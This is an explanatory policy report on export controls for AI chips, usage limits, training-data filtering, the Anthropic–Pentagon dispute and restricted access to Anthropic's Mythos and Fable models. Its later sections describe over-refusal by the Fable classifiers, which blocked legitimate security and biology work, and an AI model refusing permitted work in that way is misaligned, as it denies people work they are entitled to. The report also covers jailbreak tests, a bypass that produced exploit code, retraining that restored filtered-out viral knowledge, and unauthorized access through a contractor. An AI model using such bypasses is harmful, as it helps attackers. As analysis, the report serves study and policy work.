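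A statute would probably also last longer than the BIS rule. BIS stopped defending the Diffusion Rule after only four months. The new rule's origin is unusual, since BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

### Checking where a chip is

The other relevant bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to be able to show that their chips have not been diverted. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. This version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a periodic inspection, a statement by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or an electronic location check.

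Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how the electronic check works. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Shenzhen, for example, is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and light needs at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 5 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy, and an unplugged chip gives no answer. The method also assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key and put it in another machine.

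The cost looks small compared with the sums involved in a single large smuggling case, which are many times higher. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimate that the software update might cost under $1 million. They also estimate that the network would need 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of at most about $12.5 million a year.

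The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia has also argued that foreign customers would lose trust in chips with backdoors or kill switches, and critics of the bill add that those customers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The worry about trust is reasonable because buyers may not distinguish a location check from a remote off-switch. However, Huizenga's text says that the bill does not direct the government to require kill switches or hardware changes, and it would allow a waiver if the burden on American competitiveness became too great.

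The claim that tracking is infeasible looks weaker. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm the assurance, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

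Others think the bill is too lenient. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for periodic inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The criticism seems right, and it matters because the Commerce Department could choose inspections or company statements and never require the electronic check.

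A House committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026. Lawmakers have tried to add it and two other China-related chip measures to the defence bill. Beijing denounced this plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures his committee's members want in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). None of the three measures had become law by then.

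### What runs on the chips, and for whom

A working location check would show BIS that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not whether it is training a frontier model or sorting photos, who is paying for the work, or where the finished model goes.

The 2025 guidelines did address these questions by restricting whom operators could train models for and where they could store the weights. BIS has since withdrawn its general export controls on model weights, although in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two particular models. Even the guidelines explicitly allowed intentional publication, so a developer could have trained a model in a guarded, windowless data centre and then posted the weights online, where anyone in China could download them. The November 2026 rule restores some control over whom the chips serve, but it depends on where a customer has its headquarters,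 regardless of how dangerous the customer's model is. Proposals to monitor every large cluster would go further by letting inspectors check the work itself.

Boundaries around chips fail gradually, which is an advantage over boundaries around weights. Smugglers have to move every chip separately, and each one needs power and eventually wears out, whereas a single stolen copy of a model's weights can supply any number of users. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, the controls let through about a third of China's computing power, but they may still have kept the total well below what Chinese companies would have bought freely. The controls are therefore a reasonable way to slow a rival's overall progress, but they can't prevent it from obtaining a particular model.

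## Limits on the sectors and uses of general-purpose models

Controls on chips mostly don't restrict what people do with the models that run on them. Keeping a general-purpose model out of a sector, or confining it to one, means limiting its uses directly. There are four main ways to attempt this.

| Means | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Public authorities | Fines, or an order to stop |
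| Contract | The developer, if it can see the use | A warning or a closed account, rarely a lawsuit |
| Control of users | The developer or a hosting platform, before granting access | Loss of access, unless the user has already downloaded the model |
| Design, by leaving a skill out of the training data | The developer and outside testers | Usually nothing, because nobody notices the retrained copy |

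### Prohibited and high-risk uses

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. Since February 2025 it has banned a short list of practices, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions. A longer list of high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit, is still legal but will require risk management, documentation and human oversight. National authorities enforce most of these rules. They can fine a company that engages in a banned practice up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But for most high-risk uses, the company assesses its own compliance before sale, so an authority may learn of a problem only after someone complains.

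The Act fits awkwardly with models that have no particular purpose, because it classifies a system by its intended purpose, which depends on what the provider says in its instructions and marketing. A chatbot sold for drafting text does not become high-risk just because it could rank job applicants. If an employer uses it that way, Article 25 can make the employer responsible for the provider's duties. The original developer does not have to hand over its technical documentation if it has clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement can therefore leave the hardest duties with a customer who knows much less about the model than the developer does.

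The Act also leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Limits on those uses have often come from contracts instead.

### Usage policies and licences

A usage policy lists prohibited uses of a model, and customers accept it with the terms of service or the model's licence. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had the most, with 69, and OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each. Disinformation and harassment appeared in 26 policies each, medical advice in eight, and weapons and surveillance in seven each. These counts probably understate the coverage, because Klyman counted a restriction only where a policy named it in nearly the same words. A general ban on illegal activity, for example, might also cover some weapons.

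Developers mostly punish a breach by limiting a user's requests or closing the account, and Klyman found that they rarely explained how they enforced their policies. Twelve of the 30 developers released the weights of their main models. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the developer has no account to close, so it would have to find the user and sue.

A developer that sued to enforce its terms of use might well lose. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights or most model outputs, so it is unclear what rights a licence to them grants. A developer could still sue for breach of contract, but US copyright law may override some of those claims, and the laws against computer intrusion offer limited help. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction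 under such terms. Henderson and Lemley mostly welcome the terms' weakness, since the same terms can deter honest research and competition, and they would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid.

Some of this has changed. Large developers now publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse, and the EU has required most providers of general-purpose models to document their usage policies since August 2025. Microsoft sued a group at the end of 2024 for bypassing the safeguards on its hosted OpenAI models, but the group had used stolen customer credentials, which gave Microsoft much stronger claims than a breach of its usage policy would have. Other changes weakened the limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses, and the next month Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop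 AI for weapons.

### Managed access to biological tools

A developer can also check who is using a model instead of what they use it for. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes this for AI tools trained on biological data. A tool that predicts how easily a new virus will spread can help vaccine developers, but it could also help someone design a more dangerous variant.

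The framework has four risk levels. Anyone may download a tool at level 1, which has very little potential for misuse. At levels 2 to 4, users must show that they are legitimate, with stricter requirements as the risk rises. A developer that keeps control of a tool by hosting it can apply the requirements of a lower level. Carter and Butchello also consider a model's code fairly safe to share on its own. A competent person with enough computing power can rebuild the model from the code and training data together, and releasing the weights gives people the whole model immediately.

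Companies already use similar tiers. Anyone can use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. That rule also protects revenue, and it is a poor security check because a university affiliation doesn't show that someone is harmless, and a drug company is not especially likely to build a weapon.

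NTI's framework is voluntary, so how well the checks work depends on the developer or platform that carries them out. Strict checks may also shut out honest scientists who work outside well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello want criteria that these scientists can meet, and they suggest that funders pay for hosting so that small academic teams don't have to choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing. This seems sensible, because a team that can't afford servers will find it easiest to post the weights.

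### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Each of these limits leaves the skill in the model. A developer could instead remove the relevant text before training. Klyman notes that OpenAI did a mild version of this for GPT-4 by reducing the amount of inappropriate erotic text in the training data. The hope is that a model that never learned a skill will be harder to misuse than one trained to refuse, even after someone downloads the weights.

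The best-known test is fairly encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lost little general ability. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

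That is roughly 2,000 long books, but retraining on it takes little computing. One H100 chip could do it in about nine hours, for perhaps $25. Any protection from filtering must therefore come mostly from the difficulty of collecting enough of the right text and using it well, which a government laboratory could manage but a lone amateur might not.

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that filtering training data works better as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model trained on filtered data was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in larger ones.

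Filtering seems to work less well in models of DNA. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. James Black, Moritz Hanke and colleagues, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), retrained it on sequences from 110 human viruses. The retrained model predicted the sequences of unfamiliar viruses better and could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, though it scored only about 0.6 on that task, where guessing scores 0.5. The missing data were easy to find in this case because scientists publish viral genomes in organized databases.

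A filtered model can also use dangerous information included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions when given the relevant text, so a filtered model with web access may recover much of what it lacks. Some people also need the skill that filtering removes, so a developer might have to train a second, unfiltered model for vaccine researchers and control access to it in the way NTI suggests.

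### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The most heavily contested limit on use so far was contractual. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual policy for the department to allow uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

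Anthropic could not enforce either prohibition. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes both as purely contractual. The company could not see the Department's prompts. Monitoring software in the government version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything.

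In autumn 2025 the Department asked to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed in early March, along with an order to remove Claude from the Department's systems within 180 days.

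Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. He also said that requiring surveillance to be lawful was a weak safeguard, because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Department argued that a private company should not restrict the armed forces more than the law does. Under Secretary Emil Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. He later said the company had suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception. If so, the Department had good reason to object, since it could have had to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly defends the designation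 by arguing that a vendor with control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that there were two designations under different procurement laws, which is why two courts could reach opposite results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on the first designation, finding that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process. By then it was undisputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model after delivery. The day after the designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The judge added that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

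On 25 September, a divided appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority held the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent authorised national-security work. The finding that Anthropic can't alter a delivered model doesn't fully resolve this concern, because the company also trains the next one. However, the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind.

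On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The Department expected to finish moving all classified work to other models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

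Neither court had to decide whether a developer can enforce a usage policy against a customer who breaks it, and nobody accused the Department of breaking this one. The dispute does show that one company's terms can do little to prevent a use that a large buyer wants to keep open. Anthropic held to its limits and lost the customer, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours. The limits still caused the Department some difficulty, since it spent months replacing a model whose capabilities Hegseth himself had called "exquisite". A developer has such leverage only while its model is clearly better than the alternatives.

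### Intended use in medicine

Medicine has long had limits on use that bind the seller but not the user. The US Food and Drug Administration clears a medical device for an intended use, which the manufacturer states on the label. A doctor may use the device for something else, because the agency does not regulate how doctors practise. For years, doctors put stents cleared for bile ducts into patients' arteries. The manufacturer, however, may not promote such a use. Similar rules apply to drugs, and in 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion in a settlement that mainly concerned promoting drugs for unapproved uses.

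Doctors often prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. David Radley and colleagues, in *Off-label prescribing among office-based physicians* (2006), estimated that such uses made up 21% of US prescriptions for common drugs in 2001, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. So a drug's label doesn't limit its use very well, even among trained users. Regulators tolerate this partly because doctors can lose their licences or be sued by patients, and partly because some unapproved uses turn out to be the best treatment available.

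People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no such training, and the developer can often stay outside the device rules by making no medical claims. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. That month it launched a health product, which it said was not for diagnosis or treatment. A rule on marketing would still do some good, since people are more likely to rely on a product that its maker recommends for the purpose, but it would do nothing about deliberate misuse.

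### Whether to build narrow systems instead

Some people conclude that developers should build systems that can do only one kind of task. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many specialised services could provide most of what people want from advanced AI, without a single general agent. A narrow system is easier to test because it can behave in fewer ways, and its faults are less likely to spread into unrelated work. AlphaFold, for example, has been very useful to biologists but cannot write malware or manipulate anyone.

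The main objection is that buyers pay for generality. A firm with thirty kinds of task would rather buy and check one model than thirty, and ordinary jobs often span several subjects. An insurance assistant, for instance, has to understand some medicine and law. General models have also tended to catch up with specialised ones. Bloomberg announced a 50-billion-parameter language model for finance in March 2023, and within months other researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several of the same financial tests. The Defense Department was an extreme case of a buyer wanting generality, since it wanted every lawful use and would not accept two exceptions.

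This objection is strong for office software but weaker where customers buy a result. A passenger just wants a ride, so Waymo loses nothing by selling a system that can only drive, and only in a limited area. The same is probably true of a machine that reads X-rays.

Narrow systems aren't always safe either. NTI wrote its framework for narrow tools, some of which are dangerous because they are very good at one thing. A general agent can also operate a narrow tool for someone who lacks the skill to use it. A few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees saw this as a reason to check users even when the developer hosts the tool, because the check helps keep out language models and other bots.

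A more realistic option is a general model with a few specific gaps. Most customers would never notice that a model knew little about making viruses more transmissible, so a developer could filter out that knowledge at almost no commercial cost. This would work much less well for hacking, because finding flaws in software takes nearly the same skills as writing it, and writing software is one of the main things customers pay for. A developer that can't easily remove a dangerous skill like this has to decide who gets to use the model.

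## Claude Mythos and access for vetted organisations only

Anthropic faced that decision with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave about fifty organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

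### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source software (which anyone can read and reuse) for flaws, and to run practice attacks on their own systems.

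Anthropic limited who could access the model. Partners sent requests to a hosted version, through Anthropic or one of three large cloud providers, and never needed the weights. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of their use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

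The model's early finds explain the caution. It discovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to work overnight and found complete exploits in the morning. That is probably the best argument for restricting who could use it, because an attacker would need access more than skill.

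### What the partners found and fixed

A 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Outsiders can't check most of these totals, since the details stay secret until users have installed the patches. But tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the general picture, as Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

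Anthropic published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Open-source flaws, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those rated serious, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
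| Of those disclosed, patched | 75 |

The model was right about 91% of the flaws people checked, although they agreed that a flaw was serious in only 62% of cases. The harder work now was reproducing each flaw, reporting it, writing a patch and getting users to install it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, counts 1,596 disclosed flaws, apparently of all severities, in 281 projects, with only 97 confirmed as patched. The patch count is probably too low, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Most maintainers were also still within the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public.

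Labour seems to have limited the repairs more than the model's skill did. Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, around the start of May. In three weeks, customers patched over 2,100 flaws through it using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model. They were fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic does not give the flaws' severity, and many may have been minor.

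### Access from outside the programme

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since launch day. They reached it through an outside contractor's environment, apparently with help from someone who worked for a contractor. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it presumably still had access shortly before the report.

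The group said it acted out of curiosity. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays Bloomberg's report that the members used the model for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks. That report seems to rely largely on the group's own account.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems or that access had extended beyond the contractor's environment. In late April, VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation since. It should be able to answer both questions, because a company that hosts a model can normally check its records of who used it and for what.

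If the group's account is true, the leak did little direct harm, but it still casts doubt on how well the access limits worked. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests that it had not itself detected two weeks of regular use. The leak also came through a supplier, so a risk estimate covering only the fifty partners would have missed it. Some of the criticism was about who was still waiting for access. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) contrasts the group with CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

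### From 50 organisations to 200

Anthropic soon wanted to admit about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the government objected because officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model. The National Security Agency was already using it. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and described its talks with the government as collaborative, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

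The worry about misuse was reasonable, since access had just leaked through a contractor. But the worry about computing power was one a customer would have, and a government that relies on a model has a reason unrelated to safety to keep others out. This makes it an awkward judge of who should get access.

On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that approximately 150 new organisations were joining roughly 50 existing ones, which makes about 200 in total, although TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) gives the total as about 150. The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security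 requirements before getting access. The company says it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, so the White House had presumably dropped its opposition.

### One model in two versions

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone and offered Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, with a few biologists to follow. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

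SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* explains that the cybersecurity check has two stages. A probe examines the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision about anything the probe flags. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and tests, describes a further safeguard on work to develop frontier language models. Anthropic later revised this safeguard so that an Opus model takes over there too.

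For the general public, then, Anthropic replaced a limit on who could use the model with limits on how it could be used. The speed of the change is awkward for the company. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release, but seven days later it said that it had them.

Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to allow legitimate work. Fable's safeguards were strong but imprecise, which the company openly accepted to release the model sooner. It had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. Even so, the safeguards must have been either nearly finished on 2 June or approved in a hurry, and outsiders can't tell which.

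### How well the classifiers held

Most of the published tests looked for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak, the most serious kind, works for a wide range of harmful requests.

| Test before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber tasks, with no attempt at evasion | All blocked |
| Automated attacker, up to 400 turns | 5.4% success, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8 |
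| Public bounty, about 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| Private bounty, 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, 20 hours of trying to create ransomware | Failed |
| Trajectory Labs, five days, earlier version of the safeguards | Exploited a flaw in Firefox |
| UK AISI, about two days | Partial jailbreak, no complete long attack |

These are good results from short tests. AISI's is the most worrying. Its testers got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws in only a few hours, and after about two days they could make it take several malicious steps in a row. AISI cautioned that the time taken does not measure how robust the safeguards are, but a determined criminal group would have much longer than two days. The automated attacker's 5.4% success rate is weak evidence about serious attacks, because its tasks were mostly simple,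 sometimes no harder than encrypting files on a remote server.

Anthropic concedes that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly to develop that it can catch attackers before they succeed. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the dangerous capability is still in the model.

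A bypass became known within days of the launch. Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The report led to a US government order on 12 June that took both models offline, and the government did not fully lift it until 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1, though it graded severity on a scale it had drafted itself.

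### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Fable's classifiers are meant to block work with little defensive value, such as creating ransomware. They also block penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, because they can't verify that permission. They block a large share of lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, and are supposed to allow routine jobs like debugging. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

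Security researchers complained almost immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said that Fable rejected even a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure is low because most users never ask about security or biology. For some specialists, the model was close to useless. They could still get an answer from Opus 4.8, which CyberScoop describes as impressive at security work, though its own system card rates it well below Mythos Preview.

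Biologists fared worse because Fable launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly by allowing everyday health and educational questions, but Fable was still unusable for professional biology research.

The blocks have since become less frequent. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that more than half of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked did not need to be blocked.

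### Who can use Mythos now

Anthropic has widened access to the unblocked abilities more slowly. In August it began offering Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and returns flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the main danger comes from direct access, because someone who can only receive a patch cannot ask the model for an exploit. This argument seems right, and the service helps small organisations that could never pass a strict security review. A patch does show where the old flaw was, but the customer is supposed to own the code.

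Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for direct access through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split as before, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted applicants. A parallel programme admits life scientists. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the cyber programme's three tiers.

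| Tier | Who may apply | Main permitted work | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None, because the US government helps with each review |

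The Glasswing partners moved into the Specialized tier. An independent researcher can now apply to the Defense tier with a passport and a phone camera and expect an answer within days. In six months Anthropic went from inviting about fifty organisations to accepting open applications, but what the model can be used for depends on the tier, and people who pass only the lightest check still can't use it to write exploits. The price fell by about two thirds, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

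Some of the conditions address the kind of leak that happened in April. Organisations must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and the upper tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. From 15 December the Defense tier will stop accepting long-lived keys and require logins that resist phishing. Organisations attest to many of these controls themselves, which is a weakness. Anthropic can enforce the rules on keys and logins through its own software, but it can't easily verify that an applicant checked its employees' backgrounds.

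OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and let individuals apply by verifying their identity. By June it was vetting researchers and organisations for models with stronger security abilities. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a similar two-tier system. Anthropic, by contrast, began with large institutions and only later admitted individuals. Starting with many lightly checked users spreads the benefit sooner, but it suits a model whose abilities are only slightly ahead of what attackers already have. Anthropic believed Mythos Preview was much further ahead, so its narrower start was reasonable.

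### Whether the nine weeks were useful

Anthropic says the restriction gave defenders a head start. The case for this is strongest for partners that own their code and can pay people to fix it. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says each round of work with successive Claude models has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in Firefox. He also says Mythos 5.2 found bugs there at roughly twice its predecessor's rate, so a product that is well defended against one model may still be vulnerable to the next.

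Nine weeks was too short for open-source software. Maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a single flaw, and three weeks before Fable's release they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed to them. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. However, defenders had more time than the nine weeks suggest, because Fable's classifiers held back the dangerous abilities when it was released on 9 June. Individual researchers could not apply for direct access to those abilities until October, six months after Mythos launched. This extra time depended on rivals not releasing an equivalent first.

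The suspicion that the restricted release was marketing is also understandable. Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and fifty important customers tried it at Anthropic's expense. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company released a public version less than three months after finding no safeguards sufficient. Limited computing power may have been another motive, since a company that can't serve everyone gives up less by keeping an expensive model private. Anthropic denied a shortage in April, when the question was whether it could serve 120 organisations, but in June it planned to limit Fable's inclusion in subscriptions to two weeks until it had more capacity. These commercial benefits don't mean that the danger was invented or the restriction unjustified, and AISI and Mozilla both confirmed that the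 model was unusually capable.

The complaint about unfair advantage seems harder to answer. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products that compete with those of companies that had to wait. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic says it chose partners whose software many others depend on. For most of those it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Fixing a flaw in Linux or Firefox protects everyone who uses them, including the partners' competitors, but fixing one in a bank's internal systems mostly protects that bank and its customers.

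Anthropic chose the first group without public criteria. The October programme is fairer because its requirements are public and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the published terms mention no appeal to an outside body.

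## The US order of June 2026 barring foreign nationals from two models

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's two newest models. It tried to exclude only foreign nationals, but for the first two weeks no customer could use the models.

### From voluntary review to a shutdown

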